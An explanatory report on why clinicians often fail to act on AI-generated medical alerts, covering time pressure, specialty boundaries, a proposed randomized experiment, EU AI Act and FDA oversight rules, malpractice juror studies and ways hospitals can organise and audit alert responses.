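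Opposite habits can also produce the same rejection rate. The researchers measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of all alerts, as did those who did it for about 45%. Radiologists in between agreed with 91%. The first group may have been bypassing the software, and the second may have been checking it closely. If so, telling radiologists to pay more attention would make sense only for the first group.

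### Too little time

A clinician who wants to act on every alert may still not have time. In a survey summarized by AHRQ PSNet, primary-care doctors in the American veterans' health system reported receiving an average of 63 alerts a day, and most said this was more than they could manage. At one minute each, 63 alerts would take over an hour, not counting time spent phoning patients or ordering tests.

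*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when alerts compete with other work. Its main example is a physician assistant who watches for sepsis among 200 hospital patients during a shift. About 10% of patients need a check anyway, for example because they have missed a treatment. When there is an alert for a patient, the chance that the assistant will try to check them rises from 10% to 60%.

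Suppose that the software flags 40 patients. The assistant then has about 24 of them to check, plus 16 of the other 160.

| Time available | Order in which the assistant works | Flagged patients checked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 checks | Any | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 20 checks | Random | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 20 checks | The 16 unflagged patients first | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The assistant is equally willing to respond in all three cases, and the job is entirely about sepsis, yet the share of flagged patients who get a check falls from 60% to 10%. Someone who saw only the 10% might conclude that the assistant distrusted the software or thought somebody else was responsible.

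The model also shows why sending more alerts can do harm. Each extra alert adds a patient to the queue, and when time is short, the assistant checks some low-risk patients instead of high-risk ones. Sending too few alerts leaves the assistant with unused time. The best cut-off therefore depends on staffing as well as the alert model's accuracy. In simulations based on data from eight New York hospitals, cut-offs chosen without regard to staffing resulted in up to 40% fewer detected sepsis cases than the best cut-off.

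These results come from a simulation, and the 10% and 60% are estimates made with the help of a doctor at the hospital system, not measurements of what staff did. Whatever the exact figures, making someone responsible for an alert will achieve little if that person has no time to deal with it.

A shortage of time probably affects non-urgent alerts most, because sensible staff deal with emergencies first. The Houston study fits this pattern. When the radiologist also phoned a clinician, 3 of 206 alerts (1.5%) went without timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 (11.3%) when the clinician received only the electronic alert and the patient was not soon admitted to hospital. Radiologists phoned mainly about life-threatening findings, so either the phone call or the urgency could explain the difference.

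The findings that clinicians missed were often serious but slower to cause harm. Of the 92 alerts without timely follow-up, 62 concerned a suspected new cancer, and 11 of the patients turned out to have one. After the researchers phoned, clinicians took the appropriate action within a week in 46 of the 92 cases. This suggests that a lack of specialist skill had not kept many of them from acting sooner.

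### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers would need to send the same alert to different specialties to separate these explanations. A small lung nodule found on a heart scan would be a good test case. Most such nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers, and the usual response is another scan some months later. A cardiologist could easily order that scan or refer the patient, but would normally consider the nodule a lung specialist's concern.

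The experiment should include only patients who already see both a cardiologist and a lung specialist. Otherwise, the alert would sometimes go to a specialist who had never met the patient, and a poor response might reflect that instead. The researchers would then randomize three things for each patient:

- **Recipient:** the cardiologist or the lung specialist, but not both.
- **Stated urgency:** "please arrange follow-up this week" or "please arrange follow-up within two months". Both would be safe if the next scan was not due for six months.
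- **Named source:** AI software or a radiologist. Both would be true if the software found every nodule and a radiologist confirmed it.

The alert should open on the screen and require an answer, so that clinicians can't miss it the way Vanderbilt's neurologists may have missed the icon. Adequate responses should include ordering a scan, referring the patient, or recording a good reason for doing neither.

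Independent doctors would judge whether each alert warranted action, using only what was in the record on the day of the alert. They should not know who received the alert or what happened next.

The competing explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of under-response | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Division between specialties | Lung specialists respond more than cardiologists, whatever the stated urgency |
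| Low urgency | Both groups respond less to "within two months" than to "this week" |
| Distrust of AI | Both groups respond less when the alert names AI as the source |
| Lack of time | Both groups respond less on their busiest days |
| Individual habit | Responses vary widely within each specialty, and the same people stay high or low |

More than one of these could be true. The most interesting combination would be if cardiologists responded as well as lung specialists to "this week" but much worse to "within two months". That would mean doctors outside the specialty act on urgent alerts but leave less urgent ones to somebody else.

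The researchers could also test whether making one person responsible for the alerts closes the gap. After two months, they would randomly divide the unanswered alerts into two groups. A named coordinator with time set aside would handle one group, and the original recipients would get reminders about the other. A month later, well before the scan was due, somebody would phone about every case that was still open, so that no patient would be worse off for taking part.

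The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that lung specialists fail to act on 30% of warranted alerts and cardiologists on 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 720 warranted alerts if every response were independent. But responses from the same doctor are correlated, as the radiologists showed. If each doctor received ten warranted alerts and personal habits accounted for a tenth of the variation, the researchers would need nearly 1,400 alerts, spread across about 140 doctors. They would need about 2,900 to detect a ten-point change in the gap between specialties when the alert was less urgent.

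A lung nodule alert is easy for a cardiologist to act on, because it only requires ordering a scan or writing a referral. A neurologist who receives a suicide-risk alert has to start a difficult conversation, possibly without training. Even if cardiologists responded to nodule alerts as well as lung specialists, researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with a task that demands more skill.

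## What oversight rules and liability ask of the person who receives an alert

Hospitals have to decide who handles AI alerts before anyone has run such an experiment, and the law affects their choice. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. American law exempts some software from medical device review, provided clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. A clinician who ignores a correct alert may have to defend that decision in court.

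### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
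- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it or stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

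Neither article binds hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Most high-risk hospital alerts would fall under the second date, a year later than originally planned, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

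The duties could also be narrower by then, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit a requirement of the Act where another law on the same product, such as the medical-device rules, already gives equal protection.

Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original Act required them to ensure it, but the EU decided that was too heavy a burden, particularly for small companies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the law requires no specific level of literacy. A hospital could probably comply with a general AI course that never mentioned the alerts its neurologists receive.

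### Does a doctor outside the specialty qualify?

Article 26 does not mention medical specialties, so the competence a reviewer needs depends on the task. A neurologist does not need a psychiatrist's training to understand that a suicide-risk score is often wrong, ask the patient a few standard questions and call a colleague. But if the hospital expects the neurologist to assess the danger fully and decide on treatment, the neurologist may well lack the necessary competence.

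Authority is easier to judge. The 415 staff in Ottawa who received hepatitis C reminders by mistake could not order the test, so they could not have meaningfully overseen those alerts. Reviewers also need support. Primary-care doctors in Massachusetts said they could not reach mental health staff often enough. A hospital that sends these doctors suicide alerts without improving that access would have trouble claiming that it supports them.

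A hospital might avoid the question by naming someone else, such as a central safety team, as the overseer. The neurologist could then remain an ordinary user, whose duties to the patient come from professional standards rather than the Act. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their staff, and receiving an alert does not obviously make a doctor the person "assigned" to oversee the system. Nobody knows whether regulators will accept this reading, because these duties have not yet taken effect.

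### Ignoring a correct alert

Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns about over-reliance on AI output but not about under-reliance. It lets reviewers disregard the output and does not say that they should be able to justify doing so. Its strictest rule requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. No similar rule requires a second person to confirm a decision to do nothing.

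The Act may cover under-response indirectly. Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and someone who dismisses a sound warning as noise has misinterpreted it. Oversight must also aim to minimise risks to health, but the article refers to risks that emerge when people use the system, and a patient with undiagnosed heart failure would have been ill without the software.

The provider's instructions offer a firmer basis. If the provider specified which clinicians should receive an alert and how soon they should respond, Article 26 would oblige the hospital to organise its work accordingly. Providers may hesitate to write such instructions because hospitals might prefer a product that requires less work.

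Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, whereas Article 26 leaves staffing to deployers. This division is poorly suited to under-response, because a provider can improve an alert's wording but only the hospital can give staff time to act on it.

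### When American law exempts an alert

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
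2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The agency still listed it as final in September. The guidance describes how the FDA interprets the law but is not binding.

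The FDA considers urgency under the fourth criterion. In the full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software that supports such decisions remains a device. Earlier guidance also counted urgency under the third criterion, but the agency dropped that in January, as it explained in a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The change makes little difference to an urgent alert, because software that fails any one criterion is still a device.

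The guidance lists sepsis alerts, ECG analysis and image analysis as devices. Applying the same criteria to the valve and suicide alerts takes more guesswork.

| Alert | What the software analyses | How soon harm may come | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Patient's record | Hours | Device, because the decision is time-critical |
| Weak heart | ECG | Weeks or longer | Device, because it analyses a signal |
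| Coronary calcium | CT scan | Years | Device, because it analyses an image |
| Diseased heart valve | Written scan report | Weeks or months | Possibly exempt, if clinicians can see the rules and findings behind it |
| Suicide risk | Patient's record | Up to 30 days | Unclear |

It is unclear how the FDA would treat the suicide alert. The FDA gives examples of time-critical decisions but no general limit in hours or days, so 30 days may or may not count as time-critical. Clinicians would also need enough information about the model to check its reasoning, which a risk score alone would not give them.

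### Are less urgent alerts checked less?

The rules appear to imply that less urgent alerts get less scrutiny before hospitals use them, and so depend more on the clinician's own review. In an FDA example that supports this, software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may avoid device requirements because the agency does not intend to enforce them. The agency still oversees the same software as a device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

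But the argument fails for most of the heart alerts in these trials, because software that reads ECGs or scans is a device even if the disease will take years to do harm. Software is also a device if doctors cannot see the basis for its suggestions, even when the decision is not urgent. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which information it used or which factors mattered most.

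The argument therefore holds only for software that works from ordinary medical information, explains its output and concerns a decision that can wait. A hospital may still test exempt software thoroughly, and the guidance recommends that developers tell clinicians how they validated it. Even a full device review would not establish that recipients will act on an accurate alert.

For the exempt group, the second half of the argument is right, because the exemption depends on the clinician's review. Several of the FDA's examples assume that the intended user has enough time and training to assess the evidence. Yet the agency defines a health professional as anyone licensed to provide care, from physicians to dentists and physical therapists. A tool designed for psychiatrists could meet the fourth criterion and still go to neurologists who find its explanation hard to judge. Developers are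 supposed to identify the intended user, so a hospital that sends the alert to a different specialty should check whether those clinicians can judge the explanation.

AHRQ calls the clinician who reviews an AI output the "final filter" and warns of confirmation bias, which leads clinicians to examine an output less closely when it supports what they already believe. Clinicians might examine an unexpected alert more closely, which would be useful if they investigated the patient as well as the software.

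The FDA also recognises that automation bias can cause omissions, by which it means failures to act because no alert appeared. For example, a doctor might skip a heart scan for a breathless patient because the software had not flagged the ECG. Preventing such omissions would not help a patient whose doctor had read a correct alert and dismissed it.

### What mock jurors thought of a missed bleed

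Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged an imaginary malpractice case. In the case, a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan to check for bleeding. AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous during a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

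The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the verdicts from an experiment that randomly varied how the radiologist had worked. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again with the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

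| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with the AI result | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Twice, first without AI | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The extra effort of a second reading may not be the cause, because the radiologist in the second version had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI result. That may have made the mistake look like an honest judgement rather than a refusal to listen. The preprint acknowledges that forming an opinion before using AI might be enough on its own.

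An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers also used a missed brain bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The 52.9% who sided with the patient after two readings is close to both figures. Reading twice may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI result, though comparing separate experiments is risky.

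Jurors also respond to being told how often the software is wrong. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A doctor who did not act on a suicide alert might similarly want jurors to know that only about one such alert in 271 preceded an attempt.

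Participants reacted individually to a short written case, without the witnesses and argument of a trial. Even if jurors at a trial would react the same way, the results are weak evidence about a recipient outside the specialty, because finding a bleed was the radiologist's job, the decision was urgent, and the scan was on the screen. American courts generally compare a doctor with a reasonable doctor in the same field, so a neurologist who received a suicide warning would not be held to a psychiatrist's standard. Jurors might still expect the neurologist to tell somebody. They might also judge the neurologist more harshly, reasoning that a doctor who doesn't know a field has less excuse for overruling software that covers it.

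The double reading is also hard to apply here. A radiologist can look at every scan before seeing the AI result, but a lung specialist has no reason to form an opinion on a patient's coronary calcium until the alert arrives. The nearest equivalent would be for the doctor to write down why the alert does not warrant action, or whom they have told about it. The experiment did not test whether such a note would reduce blame. A simple extension would ask jurors to judge a neurologist who dismisses a correct warning, one who dismisses it with a written reason, and one who refers the patient to a psychiatrist who is slow to respond.

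### Liability and needless tests

Fear of a lawsuit can push a doctor to act on alerts that are not worth acting on. In the earlier example of two clinics, the benefit of acting on a correct alert was 19 times the harm of acting on a false one, so acting was worthwhile if the alert had at least a 5% chance of being correct. If the doctor also fears being sued for ignoring a correct alert, and gives that fear a weight of 20 on the same scale, the doctor's own threshold falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

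Doctors with that threshold would also act on the 700 alerts that Clinic A passed over, each of which had about a 3% chance of being right. Patients as a group would be worse off, but a hospital that tracked only under-response would count this as an improvement.

Liability was the most common concern in the Massachusetts focus groups, but neither those discussions nor the juror experiments measured how many unnecessary tests this concern causes. Fear of liability could also lead doctors to do less. A doctor who worries that opening a message creates evidence may choose not to open it. Another may click "will screen" to leave a reassuring record and then run out of time to screen the patient. Hospitals can make both less likely by telling clinicians what counts as an adequate response, including a referral or a reasoned decision to do nothing.

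### Four ways to organise the response

A hospital can interrupt the recipient, send the alert to the responsible specialist, have a central team track each case until somebody resolves it, or place an order that goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it. None of the trials above compared all four approaches.

| Design | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the recipient | Attention during other work | Clinicians dismiss the alert unread, or click to close it and do nothing |
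| Send it to the responsible specialist | Specialists' time, and keeping records of who treats whom | It reaches a specialist who has never met the patient, or joins a long queue |
| Central tracking team | Salaries | Cases outgrow the team, or clinicians wait for the team to chase them |
| Default order | Tests and appointments that some patients don't need | Nobody cancels unsuitable orders, patients don't turn up, or nobody reads the result |

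Interrupting makes the most sense when the chance to act is about to end, as with Vanderbilt's pop-ups during a visit. The case for interrupting a doctor about coronary calcium is much weaker.

Sending an alert to a specialist makes sense when a generalist could not handle the problem even with advice. It takes more work than it seems to, because somebody must keep track of which specialist is responsible and what to do when a patient has none. For common findings such as calcium, referring the patient to a family doctor first will often take less work, and there are too few specialists to review millions of these findings.

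A default order suits a cheap, safe test that nearly every flagged patient needs. Ontario's automatic confirmatory test for hepatitis C nearly fits this description. A default order is harder to justify for heart scans. In EAGLE's alert group, 349 flagged patients had no echocardiogram. Scanning all of them would have cost about $629,000, at the price of $1,801 per scan given by Thao and colleagues. If 39% of them had a weak heart, the same rate as among the flagged patients who were scanned, each extra diagnosis would have cost about $4,600. The true figure would be higher, because clinicians had good reasons to skip some scans.

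A coordinator who spent half an hour on each of the 349 patients would have needed about 175 hours. Even at $100 an hour, this would have cost less than ten scans. The coordinator could also have removed unsuitable cases, such as patients with known heart disease, before anyone booked a scan. Tracking is therefore probably the better choice when the next test is expensive and many alerts are wrong, as long as the team has enough staff. Northwestern's experience with follow-up findings suggests that a team can resolve nearly all its cases when volume is moderate.

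A default order may also change the software's legal status in the United States. Software that directs a clinician's judgement does not meet the FDA's third criterion for exemption, and the agency considers the level of automation when it applies the fourth. A reminder that was exempt as a suggestion could therefore count as a device if the software placed the orders itself. In Europe, the power to override in Article 14 would be of little use if a clinician had to click ten times to cancel an order that otherwise went through automatically.

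Hospitals can combine the designs, but they should name one person who has to act at each stage. Otherwise a doctor and a coordinator could each leave the patient to the other, as may have happened with Houston's two-recipient alerts. For a non-urgent alert outside the recipient's field, one workable arrangement is to message the doctor and, if the doctor hasn't acted within two weeks, pass the case to the coordinator and tell the doctor.

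### What to measure

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it needs to know who responds, how long cases stay open and whether clinicians were right when they ignored alerts. The EU Act's monitoring duty gives hospitals a reason to collect these figures but does not specifically require them.

| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Response by role and urgency | Share of all alerts sent that led to an adequate response by the deadline | Counting clicks, or leaving out unopened alerts |
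| Time to closure | Share of cases closed after 7, 30 and 90 days | Averaging only the cases that somebody closed |
| Audit of ignored alerts | Share of a random sample that warranted action | Reviewing only the cases that ended badly |

Recipients should be grouped by what they could do about the alert, because job titles don't reliably show this. One group could treat the problem, a second could only refer the patient, and a third could do neither. If many recipients fall in the third group, the hospital should change where the alerts go before it studies recipients' attitudes. Splitting each group's alerts by urgency would then show whether doctors who can only refer patients respond well to alerts that need action this week but leave less urgent ones unaddressed.

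When measuring time to closure, a hospital should count a case as closed only when the patient has had the test or treatment, a specialist has accepted the referral, or a clinician or the patient has declined further action for a recorded reason. If a hospital closes 60 of 100 cases within a week and never closes the other 40, the average time for closed cases will be under a week. The share closed after 90 days, 60%, is a much better measure of the problem.

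The audit is the most expensive measure and the only one that separates sensible overrides from harmful ones. At least two clinicians should judge each sampled alert without knowing what happened later, as in the proposed lung-nodule experiment. They should also review some alerts that clinicians acted on, because the under-response rate depends on the total number of warranted alerts.

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 alerts a year and clinicians ignore 7,000. Auditors sample 100 of the ignored alerts and find that 10 warranted action, so they estimate that about 700 of the 7,000 did. From a second sample, they estimate that 1,200 of the 3,000 alerts clinicians acted on also warranted action. Clinicians would then have ignored about 700 of the 1,900 alerts that warranted action, an under-response rate of 37%. With only 100 ignored alerts in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere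 from about 24% to 50%, even if the 1,200 were exact. Sampling 400 would narrow the range to roughly 30% to 44%. Comparing several roles would require a sample of that size for each, so most hospitals would do better to start with one common, non-urgent alert.

Managers should use the results to fix routing, staffing and cut-offs before they use them to rank individuals. Many clinicians receive too few alerts for a personal rate to mean much, and Penda's experience suggests that a target for one colour of alert can easily draw attention away from another. The six-month minimum for keeping logs under Article 26 is also too short. A hospital would be free to delete the record of an alert before a scan due in a year, and the logs may not include what the clinician did next, so hospitals should store the alert, the response and the outcome together until the case closes. Auditors should review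 cases within weeks of the alert and be able to pass neglected ones straight to a clinician, because some of those patients will still need care.
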